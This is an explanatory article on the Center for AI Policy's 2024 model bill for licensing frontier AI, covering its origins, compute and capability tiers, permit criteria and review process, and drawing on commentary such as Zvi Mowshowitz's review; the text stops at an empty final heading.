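# The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024: a model law for licensing frontier AI

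## Where the act came from, 2023 to April 2024

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) was a draft federal law for licensing the most capable AI systems in the United States. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, wrote it and formally released it on April 9, 2024. It would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and required developers to get the agency's permission to train or deploy a high-risk system. The draft also included civil liability, prison terms and emergency powers. It had no sponsor in Congress at its release and never became law. CAIP rewrote it in April 2025 and closed soon afterwards for lack of money.

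### Some basic terms

Model legislation is a complete draft law that someone outside a legislature writes for legislators to adopt or adapt. It has no legal force unless a member of Congress introduces it, both chambers pass it, and the President signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Outside groups write these drafts because congressional offices have few staff and cover many subjects, so finished text saves them work.

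Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well at predicting the material it learns from. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so proposals to regulate frontier AI usually address the theft and publication of weights.

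A law that applies only to frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before training ends. The common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) that go into training. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so adding one to the exponent means ten times as much computing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model when CAIP was drafting the act. The legal research group LawAI, commenting on a California draft report about frontier models, defended compute thresholds as clear, measurable and verifiable, though imperfect. Their main weakness is that a number Congress fixes in a statute goes out of date as better algorithms get the same ability out of less computing. LawAI ranks updating as perhaps the most important element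 of an AI policy.

Congress usually hands that kind of updating to an agency. A US agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, but within them it can write legally binding rules. It normally does so through "notice and comment", in which it publishes a proposed rule, lets anyone send in objections, and then issues a final rule that explains its choices and answers the significant comments. Courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute or that the agency cannot reasonably justify. Rulemaking often takes a year or more, which matters because AI changes from month to month.

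Requiring a permit is a much stronger measure than requiring a company to report or disclose. A disclosure law lets a company go ahead with a new model as long as it tells the government or the public certain things, while a permit law makes it wait for approval. If the agency is slow or wrong, the burden falls on the developer under a permit system, whereas under a disclosure system the public bears the risk until somebody acts on the information. US policy in early 2024 relied on disclosure. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024) that the government set compute thresholds for extra monitoring and other requirements, but no limit above which training became illegal. States that have legislated since then have mostly taken the same approach.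 Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) describes both New York's law and California's SB 53 as disclosure-driven.

### Licensing reaches Congress

Licensing had been a respectable idea in Washington about a year before the act. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could take licences away. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

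In the same weeks, an advocate who writes as Akash was meeting with congressional staffers about AI risk. Akash then worked on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and was drafting a comment to a Commerce Department agency on how a licensing regime for frontier AI might work. Akash held roughly 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June, according to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by Akash and hath. Most of the staffers had no settled view of AI risk and wanted someone to explain the basics. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or helping to lead someone else's. Many staffers asked whether Akash had draft legislation for the licensing scheme. Akash had none and later said it would have been better to bring a draft, because people in Congress seemed to take advocates with one more seriously.

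These are one visitor's impressions, and Akash acknowledges that staffers are polite to everyone. Only about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, seemed to Akash both very worried about extinction risk and well placed to help advance a bill. Akash introduced several of the sympathetic staffers to Thomas Larsen, who was then setting up CAIP, and contributed to the group's early drafting.

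In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. It called for an independent oversight body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to test models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework also covered legal liability for harms, export controls, transparency and protection for consumers and children. The senators had published no statutory text by the time CAIP released its own. They had yet to settle how to define a covered model, who would decide an application and what would happen to a developer who ignored the decision.

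### CAIP and its first proposals

According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, CAIP began working with Congress in June 2023. Larsen (2023) announced the group publicly on August 28 in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, writing that its focus was to give the US government a "stop button for AI". Its staff were Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, as chief executive; Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, as legislative director; and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. It also had outside advisers and volunteers. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and it was already short of money.

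CAIP differed from most AI governance groups of the time in two ways. It wanted to draft legislation and lobby for it immediately, while others were doing research and building influence for later use. It also planned to tell policymakers plainly that extinction risk was the reason for its proposals. Both choices reflected a belief, which Larsen spelled out, that preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, and that they could do so only if they had secured computing resources, understood the risks and were ready to shut projects down.

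The August 2023 proposal already had most of the later act's mechanisms. A federal authority would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and report to Congress and the executive branch on progress in frontier AI. In a clear emergency, it could shut down frontier development. Developers would face strict liability for extreme harms, meaning that a victim would not have to prove that the developer had been careless.

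The proposal lacked a workable line between the systems it covered and everything else. Any one of several tests could make a model "frontier AI". One was a score of 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. Another was training on more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. CAIP said that the vast majority of developers would notice no change. Open-source developers answered that the token test alone covered nearly every language model of the previous six months, and that thousands of people were building on those models. CAIP dropped the token test. It defended the exam score by arguing that Llama 2, then the best openly available model, had reached 68.9 percent, so the threshold was just above what anyone could already download. It also promised a fast-track exemption for plainly harmless systems and a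 move to tiers, with the lower tiers requiring developers to report but not to get a licence. Both appeared in the 2024 act, so the criticism changed the draft, even if the changes did not win the critics over.

Green-Lowe and Kraus had met more than 50 congressional staffers before the model bill was finished, according to the introduction to their interview, *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

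### The Gladstone plan

The act first appeared in public as a companion to a report by a different organization, Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. Gladstone had won a $250,000 State Department contract for the work in November 2022. The report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drew on conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and AI laboratories. Gladstone delivered it on February 26, 2024 and published it on March 11. TIME gives the length of the delivered document as 247 pages, while CAIP described the report as 284 pages. The State Department did not adopt the report, and the first page carries a disclaimer to that effect.

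Harris and colleagues worried about two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. They arranged their remedies in five "lines of effort". The executive branch would start with interim safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, while the government trained its staff and funded safety research. In the fourth line, Congress would create a permanent legal regime with criminal and civil liability, emergency powers against fast-moving incidents, and a regulatory agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, that could license AI and make rules. Diplomats would work to extend the regime abroad.

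The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put its draft online the day Gladstone published its plan. On its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) page, CAIP said the model legislation corresponded to Line of Effort 4 of that plan. CAIP called the plan thoughtful and said it was proud to work alongside Gladstone, but that it did not agree with every suggestion.

The act's agency has the same name as the one in the Gladstone plan, except that "AI" is written out, and it has much the same powers. Both texts sort AI systems into four tiers but define them differently. The Gladstone figures below come from Mowshowitz's review of the plan, and those for the act come from *RTFB* (2024), his later reading of CAIP's draft.

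| Tier | Gladstone plan (example figures) | RAAIA, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ FLOP | Low concern: initially, below 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2 | From 10²³ FLOP | Medium concern: initially, from 10²⁴ FLOP, unless a higher tier applies |
| 3 | From 10²⁴ FLOP, or 70 percent on MMLU | High concern: a capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or very near the frontier |
| 4 | From 10²⁵ FLOP; too dangerous to develop for now | Extremely high concern: the agency to write a definition within 12 months |

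On these numbers, GPT-4 would have fallen in Gladstone's top tier, among systems that nobody should yet build. The act had no such ceiling on compute and began its oversight at ten times Gladstone's level. This gap should not be given too much weight, because one of the report's authors replied to Mowshowitz that all its thresholds were meant to illustrate a method, not to recommend specific limits. The method started from a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current best. Harris and colleagues worked through an example that aimed to keep a GPT-4 equivalent 18 months away under worst-case assumptions, but they expected regulators to choose their own figures.

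The plan and CAIP's draft differ more significantly on open models. According to TIME, the plan urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the plan, argued that publication is irreversible and that users can then cheaply strip a model's safeguards. CAIP's draft required the new agency to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source systems case by case. Mowshowitz thought this was incoherent, because an open model could hardly satisfy the act's other criteria.

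It is only partly clear who drafted what first. Gladstone's contract predates CAIP, and Gladstone spent thirteen months on the plan. But CAIP had publicly proposed licensing, hardware monitoring, strict liability and emergency powers by August 2023, half a year before Gladstone delivered the plan. The 70 percent exam score also appeared in CAIP's proposal before it appeared in Gladstone's. The shared name of the agency weakly suggests that Gladstone came first, since the plan is dated February 26, two weeks before CAIP posted the act. Two weeks is little time to write a statute of more than twenty sections, so CAIP probably had most of its text before the plan was finished. The word "corresponds" describes a match in content, and CAIP did not say whether either group had borrowed from the other. Most likely, the two exchanged ideas or drew on the same people during 2023.

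### The formal release

CAIP released the act a second time on April 9, 2024, this time with a press statement. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) listed the new agency, the risk tiers, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and protection for whistleblowers. Green-Lowe, by then executive director, argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully, and that leading developers had acknowledged this. Neither the statement nor the act's new web page, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), mentioned Gladstone, and CAIP gave no reason for the omission. On the web page, CAIP said it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the text and offered to help adapt portions of it.

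The page linked to the full statute, a one-page summary and a section-by-section explainer. This account of the provisions relies on CAIP's own descriptions and on Mowshowitz, who went through the draft section by section and quoted several clauses. He favours strong regulation of frontier AI but disliked many of the draft's details. He skipped what he took to be boilerplate and at first relied on a summary by Gemini, Google's AI model, for the sections on rulemaking, so the evidence is weakest there.

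## Which AI systems the act covered

The 2024 act replaced the tests in CAIP's first proposal with four tiers, and each tier above the lowest carried heavier duties. CAIP described the first three tiers mainly by what a system could do, and set a compute threshold only between low and medium concern.

### Major security risks

The tiers depend on the term "major security risk", which the act used for the large-scale dangers that justified its controls. Mowshowitz quotes the clauses that define the tiers but not the definition of this term, so the best evidence of its meaning is the act's examples. The medium-concern clause lists threats whose development an AI system might substantially accelerate, namely bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous artificial agents. For the top tier, CAIP added help with weapons of mass destruction, a system's ability to copy itself without human help,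 and scientific or engineering progress fast enough to endanger national security.

All of these endanger very large numbers of people. On its page for the 2025 edition, the Center for AI Policy said the edition dealt with risks that could kill millions of people or cause civilization to collapse, as distinct from problems such as job loss, bias and invasion of privacy. The 2024 text does not use that wording, but its examples fit the description.

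### Low, medium and high concern

A low-concern system has no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. Initially, a system counted as low concern if its final training run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Mowshowitz presumes that its developer had no duties. A thousand Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of the time, would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent of their peak speed. The chip speed comes from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report by the research group Epoch AI.

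A medium-concern system was one with a small chance of acquiring at least one capability that could pose major security risks. The category was meant to leave a margin for error in case a system turned out somewhat more powerful or less well controlled than its developer expected. Its threshold was initially the same 10²⁴.

Developers of medium-concern systems did not need a permit, but they had to register a training plan in advance. The plan had to give:

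- who was doing the training
- the maximum compute
- the purpose of the system
- the place of training, including any cloud services
- the system's final scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability

Mowshowitz found it odd to ask for final scores before training had started. CAIP may have meant forecasts, since the act elsewhere gave permit applicants credit for showing that they could forecast capabilities.

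Once training began, the developer had to test the system every month. If it scored 80 percent on any benchmark on the act's list, it counted as high concern, and the developer had to stop training and report to the agency. A developer could start a run without knowing whether it would need permits, and a run that went well could be halted partway through, leaving expensive chips idle. This gave developers a reason to want low scores, and the act made it a crime to sabotage a benchmark on purpose. Monthly tests are also fairly infrequent compared with the length of a training run. Epoch AI takes 100 days as a starting point for the length of the largest runs, which leaves time for about three tests. The month-long run described above might end at about the time of its first test.

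A system could enter the high-concern tier by having a dangerous capability or by being at or very near the frontier. High-concern systems would have needed permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. CAIP included frontier systems, even without evidence of danger, on the grounds that nobody yet fully understood the threats they posed. The frontier threshold would have risen as better models appeared, without any action by the agency, and older models would have left the tier unless they had a dangerous capability.

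The act's definitions can overlap. The medium-concern clause excludes systems that belong in a higher tier, but the low-concern clause, as Mowshowitz quotes it, has no such exception. A small model built to design pathogens could count as low concern because of its compute and as high concern because of its abilities, and the agency or a court would have had to decide which clause prevailed. This overlap matters more now than it did in 2024, because abilities once limited to frontier systems have spread to models that need little computing, as Puri (2026) reports in *Small models, big threats*. Two of the causes are compression, which shrinks a finished model, and agentic workflows, in which a model completes a task in many steps.

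The phrase "final training run" is also open to interpretation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only pre-training, the large main run, partly because research on how ability grows with compute is based on it. California's later law on frontier models, in the text published by Counsel Stack, also counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. The act's wording seems closer to counting pre-training alone. If so, a developer could improve a model considerably after pre-training without moving it out of the low-concern tier.

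### Classifying real models

A common estimate of training compute needs only two numbers, the model's parameters (the numbers in its weights) and the tokens it trained on:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token during training. It does about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. The table applies the estimate to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to two sizes of Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024.

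| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Starting tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Low concern |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Low concern |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | At least medium concern |

Epoch AI gives the same figures for the two Llama models. A model's tier depends on how much text it trained on as well as its size. GPT-3 has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smaller Llama but trained on far less text, and both fall below 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses that threshold at about 11 billion parameters.

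Llama 3 70B is listed with "at least" because its training compute ruled out only the lowest tier. To place the model exactly, the agency would have had to look at its benchmark scores and decide whether it was "very near" the frontier. The act did not define "very near" numerically, and Llama 3 70B was trained with roughly a third as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4, trained with about 21 times the threshold compute, was one of the best models available in April 2024 and would clearly have met the frontier test.

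### Extremely high concern

The act gave the agency 12 months from passage to define an extremely high-concern system and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying one. In doing so, the agency had to consider whether:

- the system's architecture is fundamentally safe
- there are mathematical proofs that the system is robustly aligned, meaning that it would keep to its intended goals even in unusual conditions
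- the system is inherently unable to assist with weapons of mass destruction
- the system is inherently unable to replicate on its own
- the system is inherently unable to accelerate science or engineering enough to create national security risks

These standards are much harder to meet than an ordinary safety test. To show that a model is inherently unable to help with a weapon, a developer would have to show that it couldn't help even users who get past its safeguards. A record of the model refusing thousands of such requests is only evidence about the safeguards.

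Mowshowitz thinks the answer to every item on the list is no for any system that belongs in the tier. A system that can help with weapons, copy itself or dangerously speed up research fails, while one that cannot is probably not very capable, and the agency has put it in the wrong tier. He allows that this could change if someone discovers a safer architecture, or if a research plan by David Dalrymple (known as Davidad), who works on mathematical guarantees for AI, produces a usable proof. Until then, he reads the tier as a formal ban on creating or deploying systems beyond certain thresholds, which he considers correct policy if the thresholds are in the right place.

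He is probably right about the practical effect, although the text is a little weaker than a ban. The agency had to weigh the five considerations, but a system did not have to satisfy all of them, so a permissive Administrator might have approved one that failed some. The 30-month deadline also concerned deployment, and it is less clear what would have stopped a company from training such a system under a high-concern permit and using it internally. The tier is probably best described as a conditional ban on deployment, which would have lasted until developers had safety techniques that did not exist in 2024.

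The act did not define where the tier would begin. Mowshowitz complained that CAIP should have proposed at least a provisional definition, since an agency without one could set the threshold far too high or far too low. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had left similar gaps in their own safety frameworks.

The timetable was also a problem, because if the agency used all the time it had, it would have gone 18 months with a definition of the most dangerous systems but no special rules for deploying them. The high-concern permits would presumably have applied in the meantime. If the compute in the largest training runs grew 4.6 times a year, as Epoch AI's median projection assumes, the largest run at the end of the 30 months would have used about 45 times as much compute as the largest run when the law passed.

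### Existing systems and the yearly review

The act exempted existing systems from the permit requirement, so GPT-4 could have stayed on the market without one. CAIP had little choice but to exempt existing open models, because people had already downloaded the weights and no agency could have recalled them. The exemption helped less for companies that keep revising their models, since the act required a new permit for a substantial change. Its benefit to them would have depended largely on how far they could alter an exempt model before the agency treated it as a new one.

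The act required the Administrator to review the thresholds for high concern by September 1 each year and fix any that were not adequate. Mowshowitz objected that this duty could only tighten the rules. A threshold that has become needlessly strict is still adequate, so the review would have given the agency no reason to relax it. He suggested asking whether each threshold was "adequate and necessary". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, made a similar complaint in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He described the act's provisions for updating rules as a one-way ratchet that made it difficult to "weaken or loosen" them.

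Tightening a threshold should arguably be easier than loosening it, because a threshold that is too strict costs developers time and money, while one that is too lax might let through a system that causes a catastrophe. But abilities that are unusual one year are often common the next, so a review that could only tighten the thresholds would have left the agency supervising more and more ordinary systems. The review covered only the thresholds for high concern, but the agency could have changed the 10²⁴ threshold by rule, since the act used that number only "initially".

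### The fast track for narrow tools

For specialized tools, the act offered a fast-track form of less than two pages and no application fee. Its examples were:

- self-driving cars and navigation systems
- recommendation engines and search engines
- fraud detection
- weather forecasting and economic forecasting
- tools for locating mineral deposits
- image generators

Mowshowitz accepted the start of the list but became less confident towards the end. The act described image generators as typically taking no more than thirty words of text, and he thought a system with such a short input could still do frightening things. More broadly, he argued that the agency should judge a system by its underlying capabilities, because it cannot be sure that people will use the system only as the applicant claims. He could see the sense of the fast track for a company that slightly adjusts an existing general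 model to recommend products.

Few image generators would have needed the form based on compute alone. Epoch AI reports that the well-known Stable Diffusion 3 used less than 10²³ FLOP, under a tenth of the amount needed to leave the low-concern tier. As of mid-2025, Epoch had not identified any image model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Video generators are larger, and Epoch believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 both passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but the act's examples did not include video.

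Jules Robins, who read the draft at Mowshowitz's request and liked most of it, raised a harder problem. A developer might train a powerful model for a narrow purpose and end up with a general one. For example, a model trained to predict supply and demand might do best by learning to forecast events across the whole world. Mowshowitz replied that a narrow stated purpose might not have reduced a developer's obligations much under the act, though he agreed that the loophole needed watching. The example is still a problem for CAIP because economic forecasting was on the fast-track list. The tier definitions would have covered a forecasting model that became dangerous, but only if someone tested it for abilities its developer had not intended.

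Chilson wrote in Reason that the new agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe (2024) replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the article was deeply misleading. He wrote that the act "explicitly exempts" weather models and concentrates on the most advanced and potentially dangerous systems.

Green-Lowe and Chilson both overstated their case. A fast-track applicant still had to send the agency a form, and the agency had to accept it, so "exempts" is too strong. Green-Lowe's description of the act's targets also leaves out the medium-concern tier, which started well below the frontier. Chilson's phrase suggests that forecasters would have faced the same controls as weapons developers, but the act listed weather forecasting among the systems that deserved easier treatment. The form would also have mattered only for a weather model that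 reached the high-concern tier. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed model above 10²⁵ FLOP outside language, image and video.

### How the 10²⁴ threshold has aged

Mowshowitz thought from the beginning that the model law's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP was too low. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the US government's later AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Shortly before the model law's formal release, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that even the European threshold would catch more companies than regulators expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a training run. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimates that 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly $10 million, so a run at the model law's threshold would have cost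 about $1 million.

The best defence of the low threshold is that crossing it required the developer to register and test, not to get a permit, and gave the agency early notice of models that might turn out to be dangerous. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls 10²⁴ the most cautious choice and warns of unnecessary burdens, but it also recommends compute as a first filter for deciding which models need closer evaluation, which is roughly how the medium-concern tier worked. Still, monthly tests and a possible order to stop would have been a real burden for a company spending $1 million on a model far behind the leaders.

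In 2024 Epoch AI had confirmed 81 models above 10²³ FLOP and suspected another 86. By May 2025 it put the total at 324 or more, and at about the same time it counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. The number above 10²⁴ must have been between those two totals, and around a hundred is a reasonable guess. It will be considerably higher by now.

The computing power used to train leading models has risen far above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, one of Google's leading models when CAIP released the act, used about 50 times the threshold. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 460 times the threshold. Epoch AI's median projection is that around 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 times the threshold, by the start of 2027. An agency that kept the original threshold would have been collecting training plans and monthly scores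 for many models that nobody considered advanced.

Raising the threshold would have fixed only part of the problem, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After two years, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with between a third and a twenty-eighth of the compute, and the act would have classed the new model as low concern. The threshold was thus coming to include models other than the leading ones, while missing some that had the abilities that had worried CAIP in 2024.

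Later drafters have mostly chosen thresholds other than 10²⁴. California's law starts at 10²⁶. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a federal bill of July 2026 defines its upper tiers by a company's revenue and AI spending.

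## How a developer would have obtained a permit

Under the act, the developer of a medium-concern system could have registered its plans and started training. The developer of a high-concern system would have had to apply to the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and wait for permission, and going ahead without it would have been a crime. A company would have needed four separate permits to fill a new data centre with AI chips, train a model there that would outperform GPT-4, and sell access to it.

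### The four permits

The permits would have covered hardware, training, possession of the model weights, and deployment. Each stage has its own danger. A customer can misuse a data centre, a model can become far more capable in training than anyone expected, a thief can copy the weights, and users can do harm with the finished product. Mowshowitz agreed that the stages should be separate, but he was more worried about how little each permit allowed.

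| Permit | What it covered | What required a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware | Substantially changing or adding to the hardware |
| Training | One particular system | Adding features that the original permit did not include |
| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Possessing any other set |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Substantially changing the model or its user base |

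The campaign group ControlAI also divides licensing by stage, but with fixed thresholds. Under its proposal, developers would need a training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, and cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a hundred Nvidia H100s. A company can check for itself whether it exceeds these thresholds, whereas under the act it might have had to guess whether the agency would consider its model "very near" the frontier.

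AI companies routinely make the kinds of changes listed in the table. If the company in the example had added chips during the year, it would have needed a new hardware permit if the addition was substantial. Teaching the model to read images would have required a new training permit unless the original application had mentioned it. Starting to sell to hospitals might have counted as a substantial change of user base. Any retraining alters the weights, so even a small correction after release might have produced a new set of weights that needed its own permit.

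The act's wording was loosest on "features". When Mowshowitz consulted Gemini, its answer suggested that a custom chatbot built around an unchanged model would count as a new feature, and perhaps even a button for clearing the chat history, but that making the model faster or more efficient would not. Mowshowitz considers such improvements more relevant to safety. Gemini's answer is poor evidence of how an agency or a court would have read the clause, but the word clearly needed a definition.

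The difficulty of defining the regulated product also affects other plans to approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines "approval regulation", in which the government licenses a product at least partly on the basis of required experiments. The paper lists this difficulty among the reasons why a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly. Unlike a pill, a model may change every few weeks after approval.

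### What each application had to show

The agency would have scored each application. CAIP listed what the scorers should consider but left the agency to write the scoring rules, decide what it took to pass, and update the criteria at least once a year.

To apply for the hardware permit, the company would have explained how it would identify its customers, protect its computers from hackers and guard its chips against theft. The customer checks matter if a company rents out spare capacity, because someone could otherwise train an unlicensed model on it under a false name. Mowshowitz thought these were good criteria if the agency applied them objectively, with set thresholds.

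The training application was harder to prepare because it concerned a model that did not exist yet. The agency would have considered:

- how clearly the company specified the maximum capabilities it intended
- how well it explained why those capabilities would be safe
- how far it had a theory predicting the way capabilities would develop
- its plan for dealing with departures from the predictions, including a full halt and a report to the government
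- its compute budget and schedule
- its protection against the model escaping during training, for example by copying itself to outside computers
- its plan for who in the company and the government would receive which information, and when
- its plan for detecting unauthorized attempts at access

The forecasts and the halt plan were meant to work together. The company might predict that its model would reach a certain score on a test of hacking skill by the end of the run. If the model reached that score halfway through, the prediction was wrong, and the safety argument that relied on it might be wrong too. The company would then follow its plan, stop if necessary and tell the agency. Chilson complained in Reason that the agency could halt research if a permitted model "proves too competent". He was right that the act treated unexpected ability as a reason to stop, but nobody would have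 prepared for such an ability.

To keep the trained model, the company would have needed a permit to possess its weights. The agency would have asked whether the company knew its customers' real identities, how well it prevented theft, whether it gave access only to permit holders, and how dangerous the weights were. The question about customers puzzled Mowshowitz because it seemed to him to concern deployment rather than possession. He also noticed that judging weights by their danger implied several levels of risk within the high-concern tier, but the act did not define those levels.

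The company could then apply to deploy the model. The criteria were:

- evidence that the system was robustly aligned under plausible conditions
- a plan for traceability, which presumably meant being able to trace harmful output to its source
- a plan for preventing use, access and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety laws
- a plan for keeping later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from making the system more dangerous
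- a plan for monitoring the system and shutting it down if needed
- the danger that the system could advance AI capabilities itself, or survive, replicate or spread on its own
- direct catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or hacking

Mowshowitz was glad to see self-replication listed separately from bioweapons and hacking. He did not see why the agency should ask about fine-tuning, since a substantially changed model would need a new permit anyway. CAIP may have been thinking of customers, who can often fine-tune a model through the developer's service.

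He also disliked the criterion about countries without adequate laws, because he thought a company with good precautions should be able to serve users anywhere. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his review, who admitted not having read the bill, thought instead that it took too little account of developers abroad, who could build equally dangerous systems without asking any American agency for permission.

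By this stage the company would already have paid for its chips and its training run. Mowshowitz thought it unreasonable to make a company spend that much, collect as many points as it could, and hope for a permit without knowing what score it needed. He wanted CAIP to turn more of the criteria into fixed requirements that a company could check before spending the money.

### General factors, conditions and fees

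Besides the criteria for each permit, the act listed general factors. An applicant got credit for its plans to obtain liability insurance or reduce risk in other ways, its plan to detect and report incidents, and its demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities. The agency could also consider the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out what it promised.

The agency could require precautions, such as:

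- evaluations and audits by third parties
- penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into the company's systems
- limits on compute use
- watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify AI output

If the agency chose not to require something on the list, it had to explain why. It could also make insurance compulsory, which Mowshowitz strongly supported. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reasons to check a developer's precautions, so the agency would have had a second assessment of them.

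Applicants would have had to pay a fee, but the draft did not set the amount. It exempted research, open-source and fast-track applications and promised support for small businesses. Mowshowitz thought any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. Chilson objected that fees and fines would fund the agency, giving it a reason to impose more of them. For a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run, the fee would probably have mattered much less than the wait for a permit.

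### Who would have decided

The Administrator would have appointed human officials called AI Judges. A randomly chosen panel of three judges would have reviewed each application with help from private technical evaluators. The panel could approve or refuse the application, impose conditions or ask for revisions. It was supposed to finish within 60 days, though the draft allowed for the possibility of a staff shortage at the agency.

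A company that was refused a permit could appeal to a board with fixed members. The board could consider the issues afresh when it saw fit, without deferring to the panel. If the board also refused, the company could go to court.

Random selection makes it harder for a company to cultivate a friendly judge, or for an official to steer an application to a hostile one. It also means two similar applications may get different answers, which Mowshowitz thought was bad for both business and controlling risk. He would have preferred a more collaborative process to being graded by a randomly chosen group. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that judges should decide licence appeals, and wanted experts to settle the technical questions while judges ensured a fair process.

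### How long it would have taken

If the company applied for the four permits one after another and each took the full 60 days, it would have waited 240 days for decisions. That figure excludes appeals, requests for revisions and time to prepare the applications.

Some of the reviews could have overlapped. The company could have applied for its hardware and training permits together, since it would have known its planned cluster and compute budget before either decision. It could probably have applied for the weights permit at the same time or during training. The deployment permit would have had to come later, because it covered the final version of the model and required evidence of how that version behaved. The table assumes a training run of 100 days.

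| Stage | One permit at a time | With overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before training | 120 days (hardware, then training) | 60 days (both together) |
| Training | 100 days | 100 days (weights permit decided meanwhile) |
| Waiting after training | 120 days (weights, then deployment) | 60 days (deployment) |
| Total | 340 days | 220 days |

Even a well-organized company would thus have waited a total of about 120 days. A developer possesses weights from the moment training begins, so if the agency read the act strictly, the company would have needed its weights permit before training started. It could still have applied for that permit along with the hardware and training permits, so the total wait would have been the same. But the panel would have had to judge the danger of weights that did not exist yet.

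If a monthly test showed that a medium-concern model had crossed into the high-concern tier, its developer would have had to stop training. The developer could then have applied for its hardware, training and weights permits all at once, but it would have been unable to use its chips for that run for up to 60 days. A cautious developer might have applied in advance for any model that had a chance of reaching the high-concern tier, which would have added to the agency's work.

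Updates would have added more applications. Suppose five companies each trained one new high-concern system a year and substantially changed it three times. Each new system would have needed four permits, and each change at least two, for the new weights and the new deployment. The agency would then have received 50 applications a year. If each review took 60 days, about eight would have been under review at any one time, occupying 25 judges if each judge sat on one panel at a time. A new agency could manage that only if the tier stayed small and the agency approved minor changes quickly. Mowshowitz doubted that a government agency would be good at approving trivial changes immediately while reviewing important ones carefully.

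### Discretion and favouritism

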